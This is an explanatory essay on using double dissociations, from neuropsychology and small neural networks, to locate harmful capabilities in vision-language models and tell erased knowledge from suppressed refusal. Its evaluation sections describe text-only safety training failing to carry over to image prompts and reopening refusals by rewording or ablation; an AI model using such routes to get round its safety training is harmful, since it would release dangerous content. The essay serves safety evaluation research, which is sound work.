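# Double dissociation and the location of harmful capabilities in multimodal models

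## What a double dissociation is and what it is asked to show

A double dissociation is a pair of lesions, one of which damages ability A but spares ability B, while the other damages B but spares A. Since the 1950s, neuropsychologists, who study what people can and cannot do after brain injury, have used such pairs to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, or on different components of the mind. AI researchers now run the same kind of experiment on neural networks. They deliberately damage a trained model, test what it can still do, and infer from the losses where in the model an ability resides.

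The inference has a practical use in multimodal models, which accept more than one kind of input. A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text, but *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers apply most safety training through text alone. Suppose a developer uses written examples to train such a model to stop explaining how to build a bomb. Whether the model will still explain it in reply to a picture depends on how it stores the information. The training should carry over if the model uses a single store for both kinds of question, but not if it has a separate store for pictures. If the model holds spare copies, damaging one may have no effect that a test can detect.

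### Lesions and what they take away

A lesion is damage to part of a system, deliberate or accidental, that is studied to see which abilities are lost, such as a stroke, a surgeon's cut or a switched-off layer in a neural network. If a lesion impairs two abilities, the result is called an association, and if it impairs only one of them, a single dissociation. A double dissociation requires a second lesion that impairs the ability the first one spared and spares the ability the first one impaired.

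The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in a 1955 review article, with an example involving two modalities, sight and touch. Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber argued that showing that touch survives the damage is not enough to establish that the region serves vision in particular, because discrimination by sight might simply be more fragile. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) explains that ruling this out requires finding a lesion somewhere else that impairs discrimination by touch and spares it by sight. Fragility cannot explain both results, because sight would have to be both more and less fragile than touch.

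Teuber held that double dissociations were "needed for conclusive proof" that a function has its own location (quoted in Caplan's 2018 encyclopedia entry, *Double Dissociation*). Later neuropsychologists stopped calling such proof conclusive. Davies treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, so a double dissociation supports separate components without ruling out every other explanation. Work with small artificial networks has since added more of these alternative explanations.

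Two patients with memory loss illustrate what the second lesion adds. Surgeons had removed parts of the medial temporal lobes of the patient HM. He could still repeat six digits in order, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. Taken alone, his case fitted the model that dominated psychology in the 1960s, in which information enters long-term memory through short-term memory. On that model, HM had lost only the last stage. The model could not explain a second patient, KF, who after a head injury could recall only the first of two digits and yet learned new material normally. Davies describes how the two cases moved opinion towards a model in which information can also enter long-term memory by a route that bypasses the short-term store. This is a more modest conclusion than that short-term and long-term memory have nothing in common.

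Associations mislead for a different reason. Two separate components may lie side by side in the brain, so almost any injury to one also injures the other. The same can happen in a network when a researcher switches off a whole layer that contains two unrelated mechanisms.

"Impaired" and "spared" also need a standard, because real lesions rarely eliminate one ability and leave the other untouched. Suppose one damaged copy of a model answers 70% of text questions and 50% of image questions correctly, while another copy, with a different lesion, answers 20% and 40%. This looks like a double dissociation because the first copy does better on text than on images and the second does the opposite, but the first copy outscores the second on both kinds of question. A single mechanism could produce all four numbers if the first lesion is mild, the second is severe, and text performance holds up under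 mild damage but drops sharply under severe damage. Davies adopts a stricter criterion from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, which excludes this explanation by requiring the copy with the image lesion to outscore the copy with the text lesion on text questions, and the reverse on image questions.

Teuber also required that the two lesions be in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study the organisation of the mind, left that condition out. It becomes relevant again in AI models, where researchers often choose the location of the lesion.

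### The parts of a vision-language model

Balaji and colleagues divide a vision-language model into a vision encoder, a fusion mechanism and a language model. The vision encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The language model, or backbone, also works on vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next word. The fusion mechanism feeds information from the picture vectors into the backbone, and there are three common ways to do this.

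The simplest is a projection layer. LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this type, has a small two-layer network $f$ that converts each picture vector $v_i$ into a vector of the kind the backbone uses for words. The backbone then processes a single sequence,

$$[f(v_1),\dots,f(v_n),\,e_1,\dots,e_m],$$

where $e_1,\dots,e_m$ are the vectors for the words of the question. From that point on, pictures and words travel through the same layers.

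InstructBLIP places a module called a Q-Former between the encoder and the backbone. The Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors. Each query collects information from the picture by cross-attention, taking a weighted average of the picture vectors that gives more weight to those that match the query. The backbone receives 32 vectors however detailed the picture is, so any information missing from them is unavailable to the rest of the model.

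IDEFICS, which follows an earlier design called Flamingo, keeps the picture out of the word sequence altogether. Its designers inserted additional cross-attention layers throughout the backbone, through which the vector $x$ at each word position can draw on the picture vectors $V$:

$$x' = x + g\cdot \mathrm{CrossAttn}(x, V).$$

The number $g$ is a gate that training adjusts. At $g=0$ the picture has no influence and the backbone behaves as a text model. (This gate regulates how much visual information flows in. It has nothing to do with refusal, which is an output gate in the sense used below.)

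The three models have backbones from the same family, LLaMA, so a comparison between them mostly concerns the fusion mechanism.

In all three designs, the vision encoder and the fusion mechanism handle only pictures, so one half of a double dissociation is easy to produce. Destroying either component leaves the model unable to see pictures but doesn't change its answers to written questions. This doesn't show where a harmful capability resides, because the model has only lost its visual input. The informative half is the reverse lesion, which removes the ability to answer written questions but spares the ability to answer from pictures. No large component of the model serves text alone, so that lesion has to separate the two modalities inside the backbone, which processes both.

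### Three kinds of damage

Ablation means switching off or replacing weights, neurons, whole layers, or directions in a trained model, without further training. (A direction is a particular combination of a layer's numbers, which a researcher can subtract from every vector that passes through.) Ablation is the closest of all the methods to surgery, and it better supports two assumptions that neuropsychologists have to make about patients. The first is that different people had the same mental architecture before their injuries. Two ablated copies of one network meet this assumption because they started out identical. The second, as Davies explains, is that brain damage can only remove components from the mind, not add them. Ablation removes components by definition, although the remaining layers may compensate for the loss.

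Unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour and to spare the rest. Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the desired answer. Gradient ascent runs this backwards and raises the loss on answers that the model should no longer give. In practice researchers add other terms. Balaji and colleagues use a formula with three:

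$$\text{total loss} = -a\,\ell(\text{harmful answer}) + b\,\ell(\text{refusal}) + c\,D.$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on an answer to a harmful request, and the refusal is always the same fixed reply. The first term has a minus sign, so training makes the harmful answer less likely. The second term trains the model to give the refusal instead. The third term penalises changes in the model's predictions on harmless inputs, using a Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ to measure how far they have moved from those of a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0.5, 1 and 1, so the second term has twice the weight of the first.

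Treating unlearning as a lesion assumes that damage only subtracts, but that second term adds a behaviour, refusal. If the model afterwards fails to produce the harmful answer, the training may have erased the information or taught the model to withhold it.

Balaji and colleagues also leave the original weights unchanged. They train only adapters, which are small sets of weights added alongside the originals, and detaching them would restore the original model. The treatment is therefore more like giving a drug than removing tissue. Researchers still have some control over where it acts, since they can attach the adapters to the vision encoder, the fusion mechanism, the backbone, or the fusion mechanism and backbone together.

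The last kind of damage is the removal of a modality, which can be done in three ways, from weakest to strongest. The first is to remove pictures from the input, by withholding them or replacing them with a blank image or a written description. This changes nothing inside the model, so it is a lesion only in a loose sense, but it shows how far the questions depend on their pictures. The second is to remove pictures from the architecture, by cutting away the encoder and the fusion mechanism and running the backbone alone. The third is to remove them from training, by training a model without pictures and comparing it with one trained with them. The weights of these two models differ throughout, so a difference in what they can do may have many causes besides the missing pictures.

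### Capability, knowledge and willingness

A harmful capability is the ability to produce usable harmful content when nothing prevents it. One ingredient is knowledge, which includes both facts and practical know-how. Willingness is separate, and refers to whether the model provides the content it could produce when asked. A researcher who lesions a model and measures only its output can mistake a change in capability, knowledge or willingness for a change in one of the others.

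Evaluators use the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the knowledge behind a harmful capability. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for their potential to assist biological misuse, built it to assess practical virology, especially troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 172 require an image. In the multiple-response format, each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who judged each statement by coin toss would, on average, succeed once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

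Human experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no image, and Reflection AI's model, Beam, scored 52%. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on an older set of 322 questions, images included, and it scored 52.0% and refused none of them. Because the two models were tested on different sets of questions, these scores can't be used to compare their knowledge of virology.

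Knowledge of this kind does not amount to a capability. Reflection AI notes that the test does not measure willingness, success in a laboratory, or how much a user gains from the model's help. The company also ran a small trial in which people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with a model as their only source. Nine of the ten who worked with Beam scored zero. This result is hard to interpret because Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests in a separate test, so its refusals may have held users back as often as the limits of its ability did.

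Refusals can badly distort a score. When SecureBio gave models a related test on human pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Those questions may have been easier, but counting every refusal as an error would have suggested that the model knew almost nothing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* offers a cleaner comparison because it covers two variants of one OpenAI model. The release variant refused outright to design DNA sequences that evade suppliers' screening. A "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the learned tendency to refuse, scored higher on the same task than any model SecureBio had tested before. The release variant would look, from its output alone, like a model with a lesion in its knowledge of DNA screening.

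The opposite mistake is also possible. Some of GPT-5.5's replies contained a refusal followed by much of the requested content. An experimenter who detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help" would count those replies as safe.

The virology test also uses different questions for images and text, so a gap between the two scores may reflect subject matter or difficulty rather than a dissociation between modalities. A fair comparison requires asking the same question in both forms, for instance once with an object's name and once with its picture.

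### Five hypotheses and their predictions

A vision-language model might store a harmful capability in several ways. It could have an amodal store, a single body of information that it uses for both text and picture questions. It could have two modality-specific stores, one for each kind of question. Or it could have redundant storage, with two or more copies of the information, any one of which is enough for either kind of question.

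On the fourth hypothesis, the single store has two access routes, so damage can block access from one modality and leave the information intact. Davies recounts a precedent from reading, the case of a patient, GR, who could no longer convert letters into sounds and who said "sister" when he saw the word "daughter". He had evidently reached the word's meaning, or a related one, without going through its sound. His case favoured a model in which print has both a direct route to word meanings and an indirect one through sound.

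Finally, there may be one shared output gate, a mechanism such as refusal that controls whether stored information reaches the answer. Under this hypothesis, the information could be in one store or several.

An invented example shows the differences. In it, a model correctly answers 80% of a set of dangerous questions in text, and 80% of the same questions when a picture replaces the key word. The researcher designs a text lesion using only written questions, either by unlearning on written examples or by ablating the parts that contribute most to written answers, and designs an image lesion the same way using picture questions. For simplicity, the example assumes that a hit lowers a score to 10%, that a miss leaves it at 80%, and that redundancy means exactly two copies, one normally used for text questions and the other for picture questions. Each cell gives the text score, then the image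 score, in per cent.

| Hypothesis | After the text lesion | After the image lesion | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodal store | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Separate modality-specific stores | 10 / 80 | 80 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Redundant copies | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 10 / 10 |
| One store, two access routes | 10 / 80 | 80 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| One shared output gate | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |

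The five hypotheses predict only three patterns of results. Separate stores and separate access routes both predict a double dissociation, with identical numbers. A double dissociation therefore counts against a mechanism that the two modalities share from beginning to end, but it leaves open whether the unshared part is the information itself or the route to it. Chater points out in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that two tasks may dissociate as sharply as one likes even if they share everything except one tiny component each. Choosing between separate routes and separate stores requires other evidence. For example, if a model learns a new fact from text and can then use it to answer a question about a picture, that favours a common store.

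Real results will also be less symmetrical than the table. A picture question nearly always includes some words ("how would one make this?"), so a lesion to the text route is likely to lower image scores too, while a lesion to the image route has no such effect on text scores. Two routes to one store could easily produce, say, scores of 10 on text and 50 on images after the text lesion, and 80 on text and 10 on images after the image lesion. It would be rash to treat the 30 points missing from the image score after the text lesion as a measure of how much of the store is amodal.

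The argument for an amodal store is even weaker in form, because it rests on an association. Text and image scores fall together, and the researcher concludes that a single store has been lost. But closing a shared gate would also lower both scores to 10%, and so could general damage. Unrelated questions can reveal general damage. If the model's score in ordinary geography has also dropped from 80% to 30%, the lesion wasn't specific to the harmful material. Ruling out a gate is harder, because the researcher has to try to reopen it by rewording the request, ablating whatever produces the refusals, or retraining the model a little on harmless material. If the scores in both modalities quickly return to 80%, the information was there all along. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, since the attempt may just have been a poor one.

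Single lesions cannot detect redundancy. If a model has two copies of a capability, both scores stay at 80% after either lesion alone, as they would if the lesion had missed its target. Only the combined lesion distinguishes these cases, because the scores collapse if it removes both copies but not if both lesions missed. The researcher also needs to compare the result with two random lesions of the same size, because twice the damage can make the scores collapse even without redundancy. If there is a third copy, the scores stay at 80% after both lesions, and the number of combinations to search grows quickly. A backbone with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 triples.

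The prediction for redundant copies also depends on the kind of damage. It holds for an ablation, whose location and size the researcher fixes beforehand. Unlearning, however, usually continues until the text score falls. If the model can answer text questions from a second copy, the score will fall only when the training has disabled or bypassed that copy too. The model then can't use either copy for image questions, so the result is 10 / 10, the same as for a model with one amodal store.

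## Patients who knew a thing from its picture but not from its name

Decades before anyone built a vision-language model, neuropsychologists had to distinguish separate stores of knowledge from separate routes to the same store. They disagreed about semantic memory, a person's general knowledge of what things are and what words mean. Some thought the brain has a single store of this knowledge, and others thought it has one for words and another for pictures. Both sides discussed the case of T.O.B., a patient whom Rosaleen McCarthy and Elizabeth Warrington described in *Nature* in 1988.

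### T.O.B. and the case for separate stores

T.O.B. was gradually losing his language, and his left temporal lobe showed reduced metabolism. McCarthy and Warrington asked him about living things and objects, sometimes showing a picture and sometimes saying the name aloud. Farah and McClelland (1991) reprint his scores in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*. He identified 94% of living things and 98% of objects from pictures, but only 33% of living things and 89% of objects from their spoken names.

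When T.O.B. heard the word "rhinoceros", he answered "animal, can't give you any functions", but when he saw a picture of one, he said that it was enormous, weighed over a ton and lived in Africa. He took "dolphin" to be "a fish or a bird", but from the picture he could explain that people train dolphins to jump out of the water, and that Americans had used them in wartime to inspect ships. A picture of a dolphin doesn't show that wartime use, so he must still have known about it but been unable to recall it from the word.

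McCarthy and Warrington suggested that the brain divides its knowledge both by category and by the modality of the question. On their account, it has separate verbal and visual stores of knowledge about living things, and a similar pair for objects. T.O.B. would have lost much of the verbal store for living things. He also tended to fail on the same items from one session to the next, which Shallice had proposed as a sign that information is damaged rather than just inaccessible.

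T.O.B. scored 33% when given names and 94% when given pictures, which is half of a double dissociation. His scores resemble those of a multimodal model after a text lesion. Of the five hypotheses for such a model, separate stores and separate routes both predict this pattern.

### One store that pictures reach more easily

Riddoch, Humphreys and colleagues (1988), in *Semantic systems or system?*, reviewed the evidence for several semantic stores and found it inconclusive. They proposed a single amodal store that people reach through a separate recognition system for each modality. If they are right, T.O.B.'s knowledge could be intact and only the route from spoken names damaged. Franklin, Turner and colleagues, in *A Distinctive Case of Word Meaning Deafness?*, describe a patient with this kind of damage, DrO, who could repeat spoken words he did not understand but understood written words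 normally.

A general block on spoken names doesn't fit T.O.B., however, because he could define most of the objects that the researchers named. Farah and McClelland found a way for damage to one route to affect mainly living things. Their artificial network has a group of units for names, a group for pictures, and a semantic group connected to both. Some semantic units represent how a thing looks and others represent what it does, and all of them are available whether the network is given a name or a picture. To decide how many of each a concept should use, Farah and McClelland had students mark descriptions of appearance and function in dictionary definitions. The students found 7.7 descriptions of appearance for each description of function in the entries for living things, and 1.4 in the entries for objects.

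The researchers then cut connections between the names and the units for appearance. After this, an animal's name can activate very little, but a tool's name can still activate the units for the tool's function, which help to restore its appearance.

| Per cent correct | Living, by name | Living, by picture | Objects, by name | Objects, by picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T.O.B. | 33 | 94 | 89 | 98 |
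| Network with 80% of these connections cut | 30 | 100 | 66 | 100 |

The network chose among 20 alternatives while T.O.B. gave definitions, so we can compare the pattern of their scores but not the individual numbers. The network produces the same pattern without any store reserved for verbal questions. This doesn't prove that T.O.B.'s brain worked the same way, but it does show that his scores alone don't establish separate stores.

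Caramazza, Hillis, Rapp and Romani gave a different reason for doubt in 1990 with their Organised Unitary Content Hypothesis (OUCH), in which words and pictures draw on a single store of meaning. Hillis and colleagues (1995), in *Constraining Claims About Theories of Semantic Memory*, describe it as an amodal alternative that can accommodate the patterns others had used to argue for modality-specific stores. It starts from a difference between words and pictures that exists even without brain damage. As Shelton and Caramazza (1999) explain in *Deficits in lexical and semantic processing*, "dog" and "log" sound almost the same but mean quite different things, so the sound of a word gives no clue to its meaning. A picture of a cat, however, shows eyes, a mouth and four legs. Someone who had forgotten nearly everything about cats could still work out from the picture that it was an animal, probably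 had fur and could move by itself. Patients should therefore do better with pictures than with words whenever the single store is damaged.

Lambon Ralph and Howard (2000), in *Gogi Aphasia or Semantic Dementia?*, tested this in a small network with 480 semantic units and 50 concepts. Each "word" was a random pattern, while each "picture" was an imperfect copy of part of the concept's own semantic pattern. After training, they switched off semantic units at random, which damaged the semantic store but neither input route. Mild damage produced little difference between words and pictures. In one run with 75% of the units off, the network recognised 42 of the 50 concepts from pictures but only 34 from words. A single dissociation between pictures and words can therefore arise in a system with one store, even when the damage favours neither modality.

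The reverse pattern, in which patients understand words better than pictures, is harder to explain in this way because damage to the semantic units in this network never produced it. The argument therefore depends heavily on patients who show this pattern. Lambon Ralph and Howard note that the two patients usually cited also had trouble with visual perception, which would impair their answers to pictures regardless of what they knew.

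An earlier pair of Warrington's patients, from 1975, looks more promising. According to Shelton and Caramazza, E.M. made 58% of semantic decisions correctly from words and 78% from pictures. A.B. scored 63% from pictures, but they give the score from words as both 80 out of 120 (67%) and 75%. With either figure, the pair meets Shallice's strict criterion, since A.B. did better than E.M. with words and E.M. did better than A.B. with pictures. But if 80 is right, A.B. answered only five more of the 120 questions correctly from words than from pictures.

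Other patients have a much larger deficit for vision, which could come from damage to a store of knowledge or to the route into it. People with optic aphasia cannot name what they see but can often mime its use, which suggests that they know what it is. D.H.Y., a patient studied by Hillis and Caramazza, named 2 of 47 objects by sight and 44 of 47 by touch. She did well on easy picture tests, such as telling animals from plants, but scored only 50% to 88% when the tests required detail, such as whether an animal is edible or which two of a lightswitch, a lightbulb and a traffic light belong together. She had no trouble with the same questions when they did not depend on vision. Shelton and Caramazza conclude that vision gave her only partial access to a single store, but an undamaged verbal store and a poor visual one would produce much the same scores. Her results do show that the easy tests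 had overstated how much earlier patients understood from pictures.

Shelton and Caramazza also object that nobody had said clearly what a "visual" store contains. The theory puts a fork's function in the verbal store, though people learn it by watching others eat, and a porcupine's quills in the visual store, though people can learn about them from a book. This objection matters less if the stores are distinguished by how a question is presented rather than by what it is about. Shallice (1993), in *Multiple semantics*, defended the idea of several stores, arguing that Caramazza and his colleagues were forcing the discussion into too rigid a framework and that OUCH was methodologically no better.

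### Semantic dementia and the hub

Much of the later evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that wastes the front and lower parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004) report that these patients lose general knowledge in every modality tested, while their perception, grammar and sense of place stay largely intact. On its own, this is only an association, because two neighbouring stores of knowledge wasting away together would produce the same result.

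Item-by-item comparisons help to separate the two explanations. If two neighbouring stores were decaying independently, a patient might lose knowledge of camels from one and of violins from the other. Familiar things would survive better in both, but the losses would have no other reason to match. To test whether pictures and words draw on separate stores, Lambon Ralph, Graham and colleagues (1999), in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, asked nine patients with semantic dementia to define things from pictures and from spoken names. They looked for similarities between each patient's two definitions of the same thing, and concluded in favour of a system that is not divided by modality.

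Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Hodges (1997), in *The relationship between naming and semantic knowledge for different categories in dementia*, followed ten people with Alzheimer's disease over time. They paired objects that a patient had lost the ability to name from a drawing with objects that the patient could still name. When patients heard the names of the objects they could no longer name, their definitions had lost significant amounts of detail. The researchers saw this as a problem for separate stores, which they thought implied no necessary link between naming a drawing and defining a word. But because naming a drawing requires producing a word, someone with a damaged verbal store could fail both tasks on the same items, as Lambon Ralph and Howard acknowledged three years later.

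Tests that avoid words are more convincing. Lambon Ralph and Howard's patient I.W. seemed at first to have lost only words. She correctly described 37 of 50 things from their silhouettes but only 25 from their spoken names. Yet on a test of matching pictures by association, her score fell from perfect to 45 out of 52 in a year. She also matched only 25 of 32 everyday sounds to the right picture, a task on which six healthy people made no mistakes. A lesion confined to a verbal store should not have affected either ability. Lambon Ralph and Howard grant that separate stores could explain the results if the visual store had a second, milder lesion. They argue for a single store because that explanation needs only one lesion.

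Rogers and colleagues built a network in which visual units and verbal units communicate only through a semantic layer. The account now called hub-and-spoke has the same structure, with spokes that handle what things look like, sound like and are called, and a hub in the temporal lobes that connects them. Damage to the hub affects every task that requires information to pass from one spoke to another, such as naming a picture or drawing an animal from its name.

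In the hub, the network learns patterns that let it get from a canary's appearance to its name and back. None of the hub's units stands for a fact such as "canaries are yellow", so the hub is not quite an amodal store in the older sense. The network's knowledge consists of the strengths of its connections, so cutting a connection both removes some knowledge and blocks a route. A vision-language model also stores what it has learned in its weights, so the same ambiguity can arise there. The model resembles the brain less closely in one respect, because its backbone serves as both the hub and the verbal spoke.

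### Four signs of a lost store

Warrington and Shallice had proposed in 1979 that the details of a patient's failures could show whether knowledge was gone or merely out of reach. Four of the signs that neuropsychologists have used are these:

| Sign | If the store is damaged | If access is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same items fail on every occasion | Different items fail on different occasions |
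| Frequency | Common words survive better than rare ones | Frequency makes little difference |
| Priming | A hint does not help | A hint helps |
| Rate of presentation | A longer pause between questions does not help | A longer pause helps |

If a word's meaning is gone, neither a hint nor a rest can bring it back, and the patient should fail on that word every time it is tested. Knowledge that is used often might be stored more firmly and so survive damage that destroys the rest, whereas a blocked route to that knowledge should affect common and rare words equally.

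Warrington and Shallice's patient A.R. had difficulty reading, and part of the evidence about him came from priming. Shelton and Caramazza report that he read 61% of words correctly after a spoken prompt, such as "pyramid" after hearing "Egypt", and 45% after seeing a picture of the thing the word named. Warrington and Shallice concluded that information couldn't pass from his visual store to his verbal one. The comparison is flawed because the two prompts differed in content as well as modality. Shelton and Caramazza suggest that a picture of a pyramid added little because it activated the same incomplete knowledge, in a single store, as the written word "pyramid", while "Egypt" added information.

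Rapp and Caramazza raised a more general objection in 1993. They thought the distinction between storage and access could be useful, but argued that no one could apply the criteria without first having a theory of how people store and retrieve knowledge. Consistency, for example, indicates lost knowledge only if damage deletes some items outright and leaves the others alone, and a faulty access route fails at random. Under different assumptions, it indicates a failure of access.

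Two small networks suggest that the usual criteria don't reliably distinguish damaged knowledge from blocked access to it. When Farah and McClelland cut connections but left the semantic units whole, their network failed on the same items each time, because some concepts depend more than others on particular connections. They add that random noise in a group of units would make failures vary, even though the damage was in the units themselves. Lambon Ralph and Howard tested priming by switching off 75% of their network's semantic units and showing it a picture of a related thing before each word. The number of words it recognised rose from 34 to 39 out of 50. By the usual criterion, that improvement would indicate blocked access, but they had damaged only the semantic store.

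I.W.'s results were mixed. She failed on the same words repeatedly and did better with common ones, which suggests a damaged store. But a picture of a related object sometimes enabled her to say something about a word she had consistently failed to define, which suggests blocked access. A partly damaged store could explain all three results, since it can produce them in the networks. The networks also show that Rapp and Caramazza were right about the criteria, at least for consistency and priming.

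### Which signs could be looked for in a model

Rate of presentation has no counterpart in a language model. The idea is that a damaged access mechanism needs time to recover after use. Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, so if each question starts a new conversation, the length of the pause between questions makes no difference. Letting the model write out more reasoning before it answers may well improve the score, but that adds computation rather than recovery time.

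Researchers with the training data could test for an effect of frequency by counting how often each fact appeared, but the result would be hard to interpret. Frequent facts may leave stronger traces, and training on them also strengthens whatever route leads to them, so they could survive damage to either the traces or the route. Rare facts also tend to make harder questions, and a model that has lost a little of everything will fail on the hardest questions first.

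Priming is the easiest of the four to try, because a researcher only has to add a hint or a related picture to the prompt. The hint may reveal the answer, so the same hints should also go to a comparable model that never learned the material. If the lesioned model gains much more from them, some of the knowledge has survived. This would matter if a developer believed a harmful capability was gone, but given Lambon Ralph and Howard's result, it would not show whether the damage was to the store or to a route.

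Testing a model for consistency requires a different method. A model that always picks its most probable next word will normally give the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the question adds no information. A researcher can instead vary the wording or use several pictures of the same object. Correct answers to some wordings show that the information is still there, provided they are too frequent to be guesses. A model that guesses among four options will get an average of 2.5 out of ten rewordings right. Consistent failure is less informative because it fits either kind of damage, as Farah and McClelland's network shows.

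The item-by-item comparison from the dementia studies carries over best to models. Suppose a lesion makes a model fail on 50 of 100 facts when given the name and 50 when given the picture. If the losses were unrelated, the model would fail on about 25 facts both ways. An overlap of 45 would suggest that the two kinds of question depend on something in common. Some of the overlap will come from facts that are hard in any form, so researchers have to allow for difficulty, much as Lambon Ralph and Howard allowed for familiarity and seven other properties of their words. The shared component could also be an output gate that triggers refusals on the same topics in both modalities. The comparison also requires testing each fact both by name and by picture.

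## Small neural networks damaged on purpose

Farah and McClelland built their network to account for T.O.B., and Lambon Ralph and Howard built theirs to account for patients such as I.W. Other researchers damaged networks to test the inference from dissociations itself. They could check whether a double dissociation had led to the right conclusion because the builder of an artificial network knows every connection, while no one can look inside a patient's mind. If two lesions produce a double dissociation in a network with no separate parts for the two tasks, the usual conclusion is wrong for that network.

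### Rules and exceptions

In 1995 John Bullinaria and Nick Chater trained networks on the 256 possible strings of eight binary digits. The networks had to copy each string, but flip the last three digits if the first four were all 0s or all 1s. The copying rule covers 224 strings and the exception covers 32. The task is a small version of English spelling, in which "tint", "mint" and "hint" follow a rule and "pint" breaks it. Every string passes through the same layer of hidden units between the input and the output, and Bullinaria and Chater set none of those units aside for exceptions.

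Bullinaria and Chater then removed hidden units or connections at random, shrank all the weights, or added noise to them. Small networks produced convincing double dissociations. In larger ones these dissolved into single dissociations, in which the exceptions failed before the strings that follow the rule. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains both results by looking at the sum that reaches each output unit,

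$$s=\sum_j w_j a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of its connection. He counts an answer as correct if $s$ is above 2.2 when the target is 1, or below −2.2 when the target is 0. Training pushes $s$ away from zero, and it pushes harder for items that follow a rule, because practice on one such item also helps the others. In Bullinaria's own reading network, extra practice on "dint" reduced the error on "tint", practice on "pint" increased it, and practice on "comb" made little difference.

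Suppose training has brought the sum to 8 for a regular item and to 4 for an exception. In a large network, cutting half the connections at random roughly halves every sum, to 4 and 2. The network now gets the exception wrong but still gets the regular item right. The regular item will fail too once fewer than about 28% of the connections remain, but no amount of damage makes it fail before the exception.

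Small networks don't behave like this, because a single connection can matter too much. A sum of 3 might consist of +9 from one hidden unit and −6 from all the others, so losing that one unit changes the sum to −6. Bullinaria found that many individual contributions were larger than their total in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in one with 100. He concludes that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before this artefact disappears. Below that size, a single unit can act as a module, and lesions that happen to hit different units can dissociate almost any two groups of items.

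### Abstract and concrete words

David Plaut's 1995 paper *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* looks like a direct counterexample. It concerns people with deep dyslexia, who misread words as others with a related meaning, such as "forest" as "tree". One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while another, CAV, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. The pair meets Shallice's strict criterion because each patient outscored the other on one kind of word. A natural inference is that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

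Plaut analysed a network from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). Its 32 letter units feed ten hidden units, which feed 98 semantic units, each standing for a feature of a word's meaning. The semantic units feed another ten hidden units, which feed 61 units for speech sounds. The semantic layer and the sound layer each have ten "clean-up" units. Activity circulates between a layer and its clean-up units until it settles, which pulls a rough pattern towards the nearest pattern the network has learned. The network learned to read 40 words, of which the concrete ones had more semantic features than the abstract ones.

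Cutting connections between the letters and the first hidden layer impaired mainly abstract words, as in patient PW. Cutting connections to the semantic clean-up units impaired mainly concrete words, as in patient CAV, but only when the damage was severe. Concrete words have many features that the clean-up units can use, so the network comes to rely on those units for them. Abstract words have few features and depend more on the direct path from their letters.

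Both sites help to process every word, in different proportions. Bullinaria accepts the result and disputes only its description. The two sites do different jobs, so whether they count as "modules" depends on the definition, and he suggests avoiding the word. That seems right, but the description matters to anyone drawing conclusions from behaviour alone. Someone could correctly infer from these lesions that the network has two functionally different sites, but would be wrong to infer that it stores abstract and concrete meanings separately. Two lesions that dissociate text questions from picture questions in a vision-language model could likewise reflect either separate stores or sites that help with both kinds of question in different proportions.

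### Opposite deficits from equal damage

Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, point out that Plaut's two sites differed in their main effects, but that random damage to either could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. They built a simpler network, in which the sounds of a word activate its meaning directly and the semantic units are all connected to one another. They trained ten such networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and cut between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Cuts between sound and meaning produced double dissociations at every level of damage, so copies that had lost the same share of these connections could look like patients with quite different injuries. Cuts among the semantic units impaired only concrete words.

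Chance may be enough to explain this. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with 200 hidden units to form 2,280 English plurals (26 irregular) and 946 past tenses (122 irregular). They then made 1,065 damaged copies of one trained network, removing a random 3% of the connections from each. Scores on regular verbs, as a percentage of the intact network's score, formed a skewed bell curve, with most copies moderately impaired, a few almost unimpaired and a few severely impaired. Scores on different kinds of word were only loosely correlated, so some copies did much better on irregular nouns than on regular verbs and others did the opposite, even though all had lost the same share of connections.

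Juola and Plunkett remark that a neurologist on an emergency ward sees many head injuries with no interesting pattern of symptoms and writes up the few that have one. Coin tossing shows how such selection can mislead. If 1,000 people each toss ten coins with the left hand and ten with the right, about three of them will get at least eight heads with the left and at most two with the right. About three more will do the reverse. If a journal published only those six cases, its readers would see a double dissociation between left-handed and right-handed tossing that arose purely by chance.

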